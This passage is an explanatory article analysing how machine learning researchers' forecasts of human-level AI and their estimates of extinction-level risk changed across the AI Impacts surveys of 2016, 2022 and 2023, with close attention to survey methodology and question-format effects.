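# How machine learning researchers' AI timelines and risk estimates changed after ChatGPT and GPT-4

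## Two groups, two kinds of estimate and two explanations of the gap

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence rest mostly on human judgement, because no well-tested model predicts when machines will match people at every kind of work, or how likely such machines would be to do irreversible harm. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys on the arrival of human-level AI, the earliest from 1972. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or AI Impacts survey, is especially useful because its questions have hardly changed. Katja Grace of the Berkeley research project AI Impacts led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

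Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences have tended to expect human-level AI later than people who have built careers or communities around its possible dangers, and to give less weight to catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the researchers' 2022 forecast of 2060 with the median of 2040 given by Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety expert, for a somewhat differently defined milestone. By autumn 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers' forecast was 13 years earlier. How much of the gap this closed, and what it shows about the gap's causes, depends on definitions that are easy to confuse.

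### Who counts as which

The broad group of machine learning researchers consists of people who publish at the main AI venues, whatever their views on AI risk. The two best-known venues are the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. Conferences matter more than journals in machine learning, so their author lists come close to a complete list of active researchers. AI Impacts invites authors from those lists to take its survey, regardless of how much they have thought about AI risk.

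Risk-focused communities are people who work on or organise around existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. They include AI safety researchers, organisations in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources) and forecasters close to both. Nobody keeps a register of these people, so estimates for the group come from individual forecasters or small, hand-picked samples. One 2022 forecasting study that Grace and colleagues cite included 15 general experts on existential risk.

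The groups overlap, since a safety researcher with a NeurIPS paper belongs to both. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives a rough upper limit on the overlap. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 reported a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and anyone who works professionally on reducing existential risk from AI would presumably report one. The true share is probably well below that, because many people are interested in the subject but don't work on it. The overlap also doesn't explain the typical answer on risk, because respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" gave the same median chance of an extinction-level outcome, 5%, as the whole sample.

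The two groups also overlap through the people who run the survey. AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, and Grace and colleagues list Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, among their backers. The team tried to limit the effect on who took part by describing the topic in the 2023 invitation only as the future of AI progress and by paying respondents $50, though some recipients will have recognised the names anyway.

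### Timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and people usually quote it as the year by which the chance is 50%. Much earlier and much later dates are still possible under the same forecast. Researchers in the 2022 survey, for example, gave a 50% chance by 2060 and a 10% chance by 2029.

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points to capture the spread of their forecast. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half see three dates and estimate the probability for each. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to each person's three points and then average all the curves. The averaged curve is the aggregate forecast, though it may not match any respondent's view. The headline number is the year in which this curve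 crosses 50%.

Everything then depends on the stated level. The survey has two:

- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labor (FAOL)** is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work for which being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the 50% year for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI. This is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have reached FAOL or be close to it.

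Grace and colleagues do not know why the HLMI and FAOL estimates differ. They point out that only respondents asked about HLMI are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents asked about FAOL also first consider several specific jobs, from truck driver to surgeon, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make automation seem further off than thinking about "tasks" does. A claim that AI researchers expect human-level AI by a certain year can be off by more than half a century if it leaves out which question they answered. Comparisons between groups also need to specify the milestone, because risk-focused forecasters often use different ones.

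### Risk estimates

A risk estimate is a probability that advanced AI leads to some very bad outcome. The AI Impacts survey measures it in two ways. Every respondent divides 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that HLMI will exist at some point. Respondents also receive one of several direct questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". From here on, "extinction-level outcome" means either of these. The term includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

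Timelines and risk estimates can change independently. A researcher can expect HLMI in ten years and still think it almost certainly safe. But one version of the direct question links the two, because it covers only the next 100 years. If someone thinks HLMI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and moves her expected arrival date from 2130 to 2060, her answer to that question should rise even though her opinion of the danger has not changed. The five-outcome question takes HLMI as given, so the earlier date gives her no reason to change her answer to it.

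Summaries of risk estimates need care too, because a few high answers can pull the average a long way. The median is the middle answer once all the answers stand in order; the mean is their sum divided by their number. Here are five invented respondents, before and after the most worried of them calms down:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 0% | 1% | 5% | 14% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
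| Second year | 0% | 1% | 5% | 14% | 25% | 5% | 9% |

In the first year the mean is nearly three times the median. In the second year the mean is more than a third lower, but the median is the same and four of the five people have not changed their minds. The real answers are similarly lopsided. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%; a quarter of respondents answered 0%, while 48% answered 10% or more. A report could defensibly give either 5% or 14% as the average researcher's estimate.

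### The capability jump

AI Impacts collected answers from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and again from 5 to 24 October 2023. Between the two rounds, OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 (World Economic Forum, 2022) and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

ChatGPT could answer follow-up questions and object to false premises. In an example from OpenAI (2022), a user asked about Columbus coming to America in 2015. ChatGPT's predecessor, InstructGPT, answered as if this had happened, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text and did far better than GPT-3.5 on tests written for people. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it 86.4% on a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's most famous result, a score in the top 10% on a simulated American bar exam, was inflated. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar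 Exam Performance* puts it at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates, and GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd.

The model underneath ChatGPT came from a series that finished training in early 2022, before the first of the two surveys, so the jump between them was partly in what existed and partly in what researchers outside OpenAI could see and try. Between the surveys there were also two widely signed public letters on AI safety and the first serious moves towards regulation, as Grace and colleagues mention. A researcher whose views shifted in that period may have been reacting to GPT-4, or to seeing respected colleagues sign a letter.

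### Fresh samples and repeat respondents

The AI Impacts survey is a repeated cross-section, meaning that each round draws a fresh sample from the population. In 2022 the invitations went to a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 replied. In 2023 they went to everyone who had published at six venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. Some people will have answered both times, but the headline results do not track individuals between rounds, as a panel would by asking the same people again.

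The difference matters because a group's average can change without anyone in it changing their mind. If ten researchers all expect HLMI in 2060, and four retire and are replaced by newcomers who expect it in 2040, the average moves to 2052. A repeated cross-section would show this eight-year shift, but a panel of the original ten would show no change.

A study from before ChatGPT used both designs. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample of conference authors and also wrote to everyone who had answered the AI Impacts survey in 2016. Between the two fresh samples, the 50% year barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 people whose answers they could match, it moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the 14-year change is not statistically significant, and the new sample forecast a slightly easier milestone (more than 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of every task),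 so the contrast is suggestive at best. Still, a steady average across samples does not guarantee that individuals' forecasts stayed the same. Panels can also mislead, because people who reply a second time may be unusual, and only 24% of the 2016 respondents did.

### Information and selection

The information explanation is that the two groups differed because one had evidence or arguments that the other lacked. Two friends might disagree about when a train will come because only one has seen the departures board, and they will agree once the other has looked at it too.

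Either group could be missing knowledge. Researchers may never have worked through the case for AI risk, or the people worried about risk may misunderstand the technology. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of the 671 researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. However, the question was about people in general, not AI safety researchers in particular.

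On the selection explanation, people already inclined to high estimates joined the risk-focused communities, and others did not. Similarly, passengers on a course for nervous flyers rate air travel as more dangerous than other passengers do because they were already afraid when they signed up. A safety leaflet that everyone reads may leave that difference more or less intact.

Both explanations can be true, because someone may join a group through temperament and then learn a great deal. Neither explanation shows who is right, since a person inclined to worry can still be correct about a particular risk.

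A similar gap appears within the survey. Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI risk gave a median extinction-level risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. Thinking about the risk may have raised their estimates, or, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge of a similar pattern in their data, people who are already worried may think about it more.

Estimates from a single point in time can't distinguish between these explanations, because both would produce the same gap, but changes over time are more informative. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave both groups the same new evidence within a few months, far too quickly for either group to have replaced most of its members. How far each group's estimates then moved, and whether they moved towards each other, is a clue to why they had differed. The clue may well differ for the two kinds of estimate, because a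 model that passes exams is fairly direct evidence about how fast AI is advancing but much weaker evidence about whether it will be safe.

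## Researchers' forecasts from 2016 to summer 2022

In the six years before ChatGPT, four surveys asked researchers across machine learning what they expected of AI. AI Impacts ran two of them, in 2016 and 2022, with nearly the same questions. Zhang and colleagues ran another in 2019 but reworded several questions, and a team based mainly at New York University surveyed language-processing researchers in early summer 2022. Over this period, the forecast date for human-level AI hardly changed, but researchers became less confident of a very good outcome and much more supportive of safety research.

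### The samples

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey that serves as the baseline. The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 replied. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, so people with strong views on AI's future had no special reason to open it. The team also compared respondents with 399 people who had not replied and found only small differences in citation counts, seniority, gender and country of origin. This is some evidence that the respondents were representative, but the comparison would miss a bias if researchers who worried more about AI replied more often, since people with the same background can differ in how much they worry.

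Zhang and colleagues had a similar response rate in 2019, but 214 of their 524 respondents skipped the forecasting questions and a few gave impossible answers, which left 296 respondents. In 2022, 738 people started the AI Impacts survey and 536 finished it.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It recruited them through an open call, advertised on mailing lists, on Twitter and with free stickers at a conference in Dublin, and kept the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of these, 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter, and 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's professional association. An open call like this probably favours people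 who like to debate the field online.

| Survey | Dates | Invited | Replied | Rate | Answers on the HLMI date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | May–June 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 259 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2019, some in March 2020 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 289 |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | open call; 6,323 eligible | 327 eligible | about 5% of those eligible | not asked |
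| AI Impacts | June–Aug 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 461 |

In 2022, AI Impacts contacted 4,271 people, a random half of that year's authors. The full list had around 8,500 names, more than five times as many as in 2016, so at least four in five of the people on it were not on the earlier list.

### A date that stayed near 2060

The term HLMI comes from a poll that Müller and Bostrom conducted in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined it as a machine able to do most jobs as well as an ordinary person. The median forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040. The AI Impacts aggregate forecast in 2016 was 2061, so the expected date appears to have moved two decades later in about three years.

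Most of that delay comes from differences in the milestone and the respondents. AI Impacts had deliberately made the milestone harder by requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose participants wanted the field to return to building general AI. The 29 respondents from the poll's group of most-cited AI authors gave a median of 2050. The closest equivalent in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) is 2057, the plain median among people who answered the question in the same format. That is only seven years later, even though the milestone was harder.

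The aggregate forecast in 2016 gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. It gave full automation of labor a 50% chance by 2138, 122 years away (Grace and colleagues also give 2136 in a later paper). Individual forecasts varied widely. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. Neither citation count nor seniority predicted a person's answer.

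A regional gap that wide makes the aggregate forecast sensitive to who replies. If ten in every hundred respondents had studied in Asia instead of North America, a simple average of their dates would be more than four years earlier without any researcher changing their forecast.

The format of the question also affected the answers. In 2016, people who named the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance gave a median of 40 years. People who gave the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%, when a consistent answer would have been 50%. Asking about specific jobs before full automation of labor had an even larger effect. The median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation of labor, a thousandfold difference, although the two milestones should arrive at about the same time.

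Forecasts can still be compared over time despite effects of this size, as long as each round has the same mix of question formats. The 2016 and 2022 rounds did, so a change between them is unlikely to come from the wording. The level of the forecasts in any one round does depend on the format, and nobody knows which format produces the more accurate forecast. Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

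The 2019 survey is harder to compare with the others because its new respondents forecast an easier milestone than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it. Machines could still fail at a tenth of tasks, only had to beat the median worker and did not have to be cheaper. All else being equal, this milestone should arrive sooner than HLMI. The 2019 forecast was 2060, so expectations may have shifted towards later dates since 2016 even though the forecasts look stable.

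Zhang and colleagues also combined the individual forecasts differently. They took the median of each of the two numbers that define a forecaster's curve, which gives less weight to extreme answers than averaging the curves. When they applied this method to the 2016 data, the 50% year became 2058 instead of 2061. The plain median was 2057, so the same survey produced three different dates. A difference of three or four years between surveys is therefore too small to interpret unless the analysts used the same method for both.

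The 2022 round allows a cleaner comparison, because the questions and the method of averaging were those of 2016. These are the forecasts that Grace and colleagues give for the two years:

| | 2016 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 4 years later |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 1 year earlier |
| 10% chance of full automation of labor | 2036 | 2050 | 14 years later |
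| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 26 years later |

Only one of the four dates moved earlier, by one year. The large shifts for full automation deserve some caution because only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and their answers varied widely. Still, the table does not suggest that researchers were generally moving their forecasts earlier.

When AI Impacts first published the 2022 results, it described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. This is consistent with the table. Respondents placed HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and about 37 years away in 2022, but six years of that difference are the time that passed between the surveys. Another year comes from the first analysis, which gave 2059 instead of 2060. Headlines about shrinking timelines can mislead when they count years remaining instead of comparing calendar dates.

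The forecasts barely moved over this period, even though OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far more fluent than its predecessors, in 2020, and Google published the still larger PaLM in 2022. One possible reason is that progress was roughly what researchers had expected, which would have given them no reason to change a forecast of 2061. The survey's narrower milestones give this explanation some support. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 2016 forecasts implied that about four of these milestones would be reached by January 2022. Two were, which is within the margin of error.

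The two milestones were poker and Atari games, and AI reached both sooner than researchers in 2016 had expected. They had given an even chance of success by mid-2021 for poker, which AI achieved in July 2019, and by late 2033 for Atari, which it achieved in March 2020. The count may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues suspected that language models could already reach some other milestones, such as writing a good history essay, but had not been tested on them.

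Some near-term forecasts did change in response to events. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059; by 2019, that date had moved to 2034. Zhang and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 milestones and found that 13 had moved earlier. The 2019 wording required someone to achieve the task and make it public, whereas the 2016 wording required only that the task be feasible. The stricter wording would have pushed dates later, which makes the shift to earlier dates more convincing. However, statistical tests for the milestones as a group gave conflicting results.

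Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 milestone forecasts with those from later rounds and found that 15 of 18 had moved later. Part of this shift was unavoidable, because respondents in 2022 couldn't give a date before 2022. A task that people had expected by 2020 could only move later.

The milestone forecasts were also largely unrelated to the HLMI forecasts. In 2019, respondents who expected the milestones early were no more likely to expect human-level AI early. This matters for interpreting the later jump because it suggests that impressive progress on particular tasks did not automatically change researchers' longer-term forecasts.

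### Less confidence in a very good outcome

Expectations about the consequences of HLMI did change. On the AI Impacts question about five long-run outcomes, the median probability for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and the median for "on balance good" fell from 25% to 20%. The median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5%.

Opinion shifted less than the halved median suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can drop from 20% to 10% after a fairly modest change in opinion. The mean for "extremely good" fell only from 27% to 24%. But the change went beyond that category. In the means AI Impacts published for all five outcomes in both years, the combined probability of the two good outcomes fell from 57% to 50%, and that of the two bad ones rose from 23% to 31%. Researchers were still optimistic on balance in 2022, but less so than in 2016.

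In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found a median of 20% for "extremely good", the same as in 2016. For "extremely bad", the median was 2% and the mean was 7%. The median for "extremely bad" was thus 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022, as if concern had fallen and then risen again.

There are reasons to doubt that dip. The list of outcomes was the same in 2019, but most respondents had just read the definition of HLMI that is easier to meet. It describes a machine that outperforms the average worker at most tasks, which is less alarming than one that outperforms everyone at every task. AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable for similar reasons.

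Zhang and colleagues did have a partial check on the effect of the definition. They showed the old definition to the people they re-contacted from 2016, whose overall outlook did not differ significantly from that of the new sample. But the re-contacted group was small, so this comparison could have missed a moderate effect. The average outlook was slightly more optimistic in 2019 than in 2016, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. The 2% figure is best treated as a separate measurement, and the comparison between 2016 and 2022 as the trend.

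Müller and Bostrom's poll has the same problem with definitions, but it gives early evidence of the gap between groups. The most-cited AI authors put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 8% on average, while the AGI conference participants put it at 24%. Both groups answered the same question, so wording can't explain the difference.

### Growing support for safety research

The clearest change before ChatGPT was in support for AI safety research, which AI Impacts defined as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems instead of improving their capabilities. Its surveys asked how much society should prioritise this research compared with the current level. The share of respondents who chose "more" or "much more" rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022. With 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022, chance alone would rarely produce a difference even half that size.

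Nearly all of the growth came from respondents choosing "much more", whose share rose from 14% to 33%. The share choosing "more" was 35% both times, and "about the same" fell from 38% to 20%. Respondents answered relative to the current level, so these results may understate the change. If society gave safety research more attention in 2022 than in 2016, a respondent who chose "more" in 2022 wanted a higher level of attention than one who chose it in 2016.

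Concern about a more specific problem also grew. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a capable system will pursue its goal even where that goal leaves out something people care about, so "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." About two-thirds of respondents in 2016 thought this pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 82% did in 2022. The share who considered it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI rose from about a third to 60%. These questions don't mention extinction, and someone might support the research because they worry about unreliable software. But Russell's argument is close to the concern that motivates many people in the risk-focused communities.

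It is less clear when this change happened. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a companion paper on the 2019 survey, reports that 68% of respondents already wanted more priority for AI safety. If that figure were comparable, the whole rise would have come before GPT-3. But respondents in 2019 saw a much broader description of safety, which included making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and few engineers would object to that. The paper warns that the different definitions may be driving the increase since 2016. The data show only that the rise was complete by summer 2022.

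### Language researchers just before ChatGPT

About six months before ChatGPT's release, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field it would affect most directly. Among respondents who took a side, 36% agreed at least weakly that decisions by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

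The 36% figure is the share of respondents who agreed that a catastrophe was plausible, not an estimate of its probability. Respondents might have understood "plausible" differently, with some applying it to a 2% chance and others only to a chance of 20% or more. The statement also differs from the AI Impacts question about extremely bad outcomes, since a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity or permanently disempowering it.

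The wording may also have led some people who were worried about AI to disagree. Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that they would have agreed with a milder comparison than nuclear war. Others objected to the idea that AI makes "decisions", because people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. Michael and colleagues concluded that 36% understates how many respondents were seriously concerned about harm from AI. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and respondents from underrepresented minorities (53%). The team suggested that this might reflect the harm that existing technology does to these groups. If so, some of the concern did not come from the usual arguments about existential risk.

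Of the respondents, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, and 58% thought that understanding AGI and its risks should be a priority for their field. The team deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they preferred, so some of the disagreement may have been about the term.

Far fewer, only 17%, agreed that scaling up existing techniques with all the computing power and data that might exist this century could solve practically any important problem in language processing. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree. This was the largest misjudgement in the survey, and it suggests that enthusiasm for scaling was much less common than it sounded. Thirty percent of respondents expected funding and jobs in their field to fall by at least half from their peak within ten years.

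## The timeline shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts next surveyed researchers in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. The forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047, a shift of thirteen years, compared with one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The shift holds up fairly well against the obvious objections, but the dates are much less reliable, because changing how the question is asked can move them by more than thirteen years.

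### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six venues: NeurIPS and ICML, which the 2022 survey also used, the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, of which 18,459 worked. In total, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in the 2022 survey. Of these respondents, 95% finished the survey, up from 73% in 2022.

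AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) tested whether payment would raise the response rate before inviting everyone. The team put the addresses in random order and offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 was a good reason to answer even for someone with no interest in the future of AI. The invitation was deliberately vague, but it linked to earlier rounds of the survey, where recipients could find out more.

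Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire. The software randomly gave half of them the fixed-probabilities format, in which they name years, and the other half the fixed-years format, in which they give the chance of a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure is 40 years, a mistake in the original survey that the team has kept so that the rounds stay comparable.) The software also randomly assigned the questions. The HLMI question received 1,714 usable answers and the FAOL question 774, while each narrower task, such as folding laundry, received around 250. Because the assignment was random, a large difference between the answers to two versions of a question comes from the wording and not from who saw it.

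The team had registered its analysis plan in advance and excluded answers that could not be right, such as a lower chance of reaching a milestone within 50 years than within 20. Answers with falling probabilities made up about 3% of the total.

### From three answers to one curve

A gamma curve represents each respondent's three answers. Two numbers determine the curve, one for roughly how long the wait is and one for how widely the possibilities spread. These numbers are chosen to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. The curve then gives a chance of HLMI for every future year, including years the respondent wasn't asked about.

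The next step is to average the curves one year at a time. If F₁(t) is the probability the first person gives to HLMI arriving within t years, the aggregate forecast for n people is (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

Here are three invented respondents whose answers lie very close to gamma curves:

| | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
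| Ana | 5 | 15 | 35 | 65% | 80% |
| Ben | 6 | 20 | 46 | 50% | 66% |
| Chloe | 60 | 200 | 460 | 1% | 2% |
| Average | | | | 39% | about 50% |

Ben, the median respondent, puts the 50% point 20 years away. But the average curve has only reached 39% by then, because Chloe gives almost no probability to a date that early. It reaches 50% after about 27 years, an answer that none of the three gave. Now suppose Chloe reads the news and cuts all her time estimates to a quarter, so that her 50% point is 50 years away. The average curve then reaches 50% after about 23 years, so the headline figure falls by four years even though Ben hasn't changed his answer.

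So 2047 is not the typical researcher's date, although descriptions of it often suggest that it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, calls it "a median estimate", which most readers would take to mean the middle researcher's answer.

Averaging the years instead would give 78 years for Ana, Ben and Chloe, which is not close to anyone's view. It would be useless in the real data, where some people wrote that a milestone would never happen and the analysts recorded this as 100 million years. One such answer among 1,714 would make the average date more than 58,000 years later. When the analysts average probabilities, a "never" counts as a chance of about 0% in any year that matters.

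A drawback of averaging curves is that it tends to spread them out, as *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) explains. The aggregate mixes each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people. A 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could mean that everyone thought it unlikely, or that one researcher in ten was sure of it and the rest dismissed it.

### How far the dates moved

Both milestones moved earlier, at both levels of probability that Grace and colleagues report:

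| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Moved earlier by | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years | 7, then 4 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years | 38, then 24 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2050 | 2037 | 13 years | 28, then 14 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years | 142, then 93 |

The team tested whether chance could explain the two 50% shifts. They used only the fixed-probabilities half of the sample, whose members had named a 50% point directly, and applied Yuen's test, which compares two averages after dropping the most extreme answers at each end. If opinion had not changed, a difference as large as the one for HLMI would appear in about one in 10,000 surveys (p = .0001), and a difference as large as the one for FAOL in about one in 200 (p = .0052).

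With the extremes trimmed, the average predicted wait for HLMI fell by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. About one of those years is the time that passed between the surveys, which doesn't change the conclusion. The corresponding interval for FAOL is much wider, from 13 to 62 years.

The FAOL shift is also less impressive than it looks. The 50% date had risen from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, so more than half of the 48-year drop in 2023 reversed that rise. The 10% date fell to 2037, within a year of its 2016 value. Few people answered the FAOL question before 2023, so part of this rise and fall may well be noise, and HLMI is the better guide to how much opinion changed.

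Forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. The surveys counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers expected 21 earlier than before and 11 later, and the average date moved only 1.0 year earlier. Thirty-two coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the count alone is weak evidence of a general shift.

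The results for individual tasks are slightly more informative. In the fixed-probabilities half, seven of the 32 tasks showed a statistically significant fall in waiting time, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Five of the seven involve language: writing a bestseller, transcribing speech, translating speech with the help of subtitled films, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. The bestseller had the largest fall, about six years. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if respondents were reacting to chatbots. However, seven tasks is a small number, and because the test counts years remaining, the year that passed between the surveys helped several of them reach significance.

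The forecast for the respondents' own occupation, AI researcher, moved the most. AI Impacts put the date for fully automating that work 25 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. The combined forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople also moved earlier. But among the half of respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked how many years it would take to reach them, the trimmed average for truck drivers did not fall, so the expected date moved about a year later.

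### Why distant milestones moved further

After a year of rapid AI progress, the forecast date for automating every job moved 48 years earlier, while the date for the average task moved only one year earlier. This is partly because near-term forecasts have less room to move. If people in 2022 expected AI to do a task by 2026, that forecast couldn't move 13 years earlier. The survey also kept all the tasks from 2016, including any the team thought AI had already done, and forecasts for those couldn't move earlier.

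Researchers may also have been revising their view of how fast AI is progressing rather than of any particular date. Someone who decides that AI is advancing one and a half times as fast as she had thought will cut a 15-year wait to 10 years and a 150-year wait to 100. The headline results fit this quite well. Between the surveys, the time remaining to the 50% point fell by 37% for HLMI and 35% for FAOL, although the drops in years were very different. The time remaining to the 10% points fell by even more in proportion, 43% and 50%. The individual tasks fit less well. Their dates moved one year earlier while a little over a year went by, so the wait shrank by about two years, which is only about a fifth of the wait for a task that had seemed ten years away.

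The size of each shift also depends on the shape of the curve. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski (2024) re-ran the 2023 analysis with new code and read off more points. The HLMI curve takes 16 years to climb from 20% to 50%, while the FAOL curve takes 59. On a curve that flat, a small change in probability moves the date a long way. If everyone had raised their chance of FAOL by ten percentage points, the 50% date would have come forward by about twenty years or more. The same change for HLMI would have moved its date by far fewer years. The 48-year shift in FAOL therefore doesn't mean that researchers changed their minds about jobs several times as much as they did about tasks.

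The shift in timelines does not seem to come from faster progress in respondents' own areas of AI. Grace and colleagues asked people whether their area had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. In 2023, 60% said the second half, only slightly more than the 56% in 2022. The question is coarse, and many respondents would already have said "second half" before ChatGPT. Still, the answers fit better with researchers being impressed by what a few companies had built than with a broad acceleration that most of them had noticed in their own work.

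### Whether the respondents changed

The 2023 survey drew on six venues and the 2022 survey on two, so the shift could have come from researchers at the added venues. Grace and colleagues tested this by splitting the 2023 sample. About 58% of those who opened the survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two venues used in 2022, and the rest had published only at the new venues. The two groups' 50% dates for HLMI differed by about three months. Their dates for FAOL differed by 6.3 years, which is small next to the 48-year shift between surveys. The difference was under a year for every task except telephone banking (1.3 years) and beating professional testers at every Atari game (4.5 years).

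Geography can't account for the shift either. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else did. On a simple average, the forecast would move by 11 years only if the sample went from including none of these respondents to including only them, and the sample's makeup changed far less than that.

Turnover within the same conferences, which take in many newcomers each year, is harder to rule out. If newcomers expected HLMI much sooner than veterans, that alone could bring the average date forward. But neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts in 2023. Those comparisons used groups of only 36 to 65 people, so they could miss a moderate effect, though probably not one big enough to move the whole sample's forecast by 13 years in just over a year.

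The questionnaire changed slightly. AI Impacts mentions that the order and flow of the questions were different in 2023. Earlier questions can affect later answers, and splitting the sample by venue does not rule out that effect. This leaves a gap in the case, though probably a small one. The HLMI question kept its wording, its two formats and its instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted.

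### Two formats and two milestones

The format of the question has a larger effect than anything in the previous section. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and named years (the fixed-probabilities format) gave an aggregate forecast of 17 years to a 50% chance of HLMI. Those who were given years and named probabilities (the fixed-years format) gave 34 years. Adamczewski found the same pattern in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format put a 50% chance 20 years away. In the fixed-years format, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years.

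Grace and colleagues answer that even the longer figure, 34 years, is below the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022. That is true, but it undersells their case, since it compares one format in 2023 with a mixture of both in 2022. The like-for-like figures are in a post that Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, published the day after that survey's results came in:

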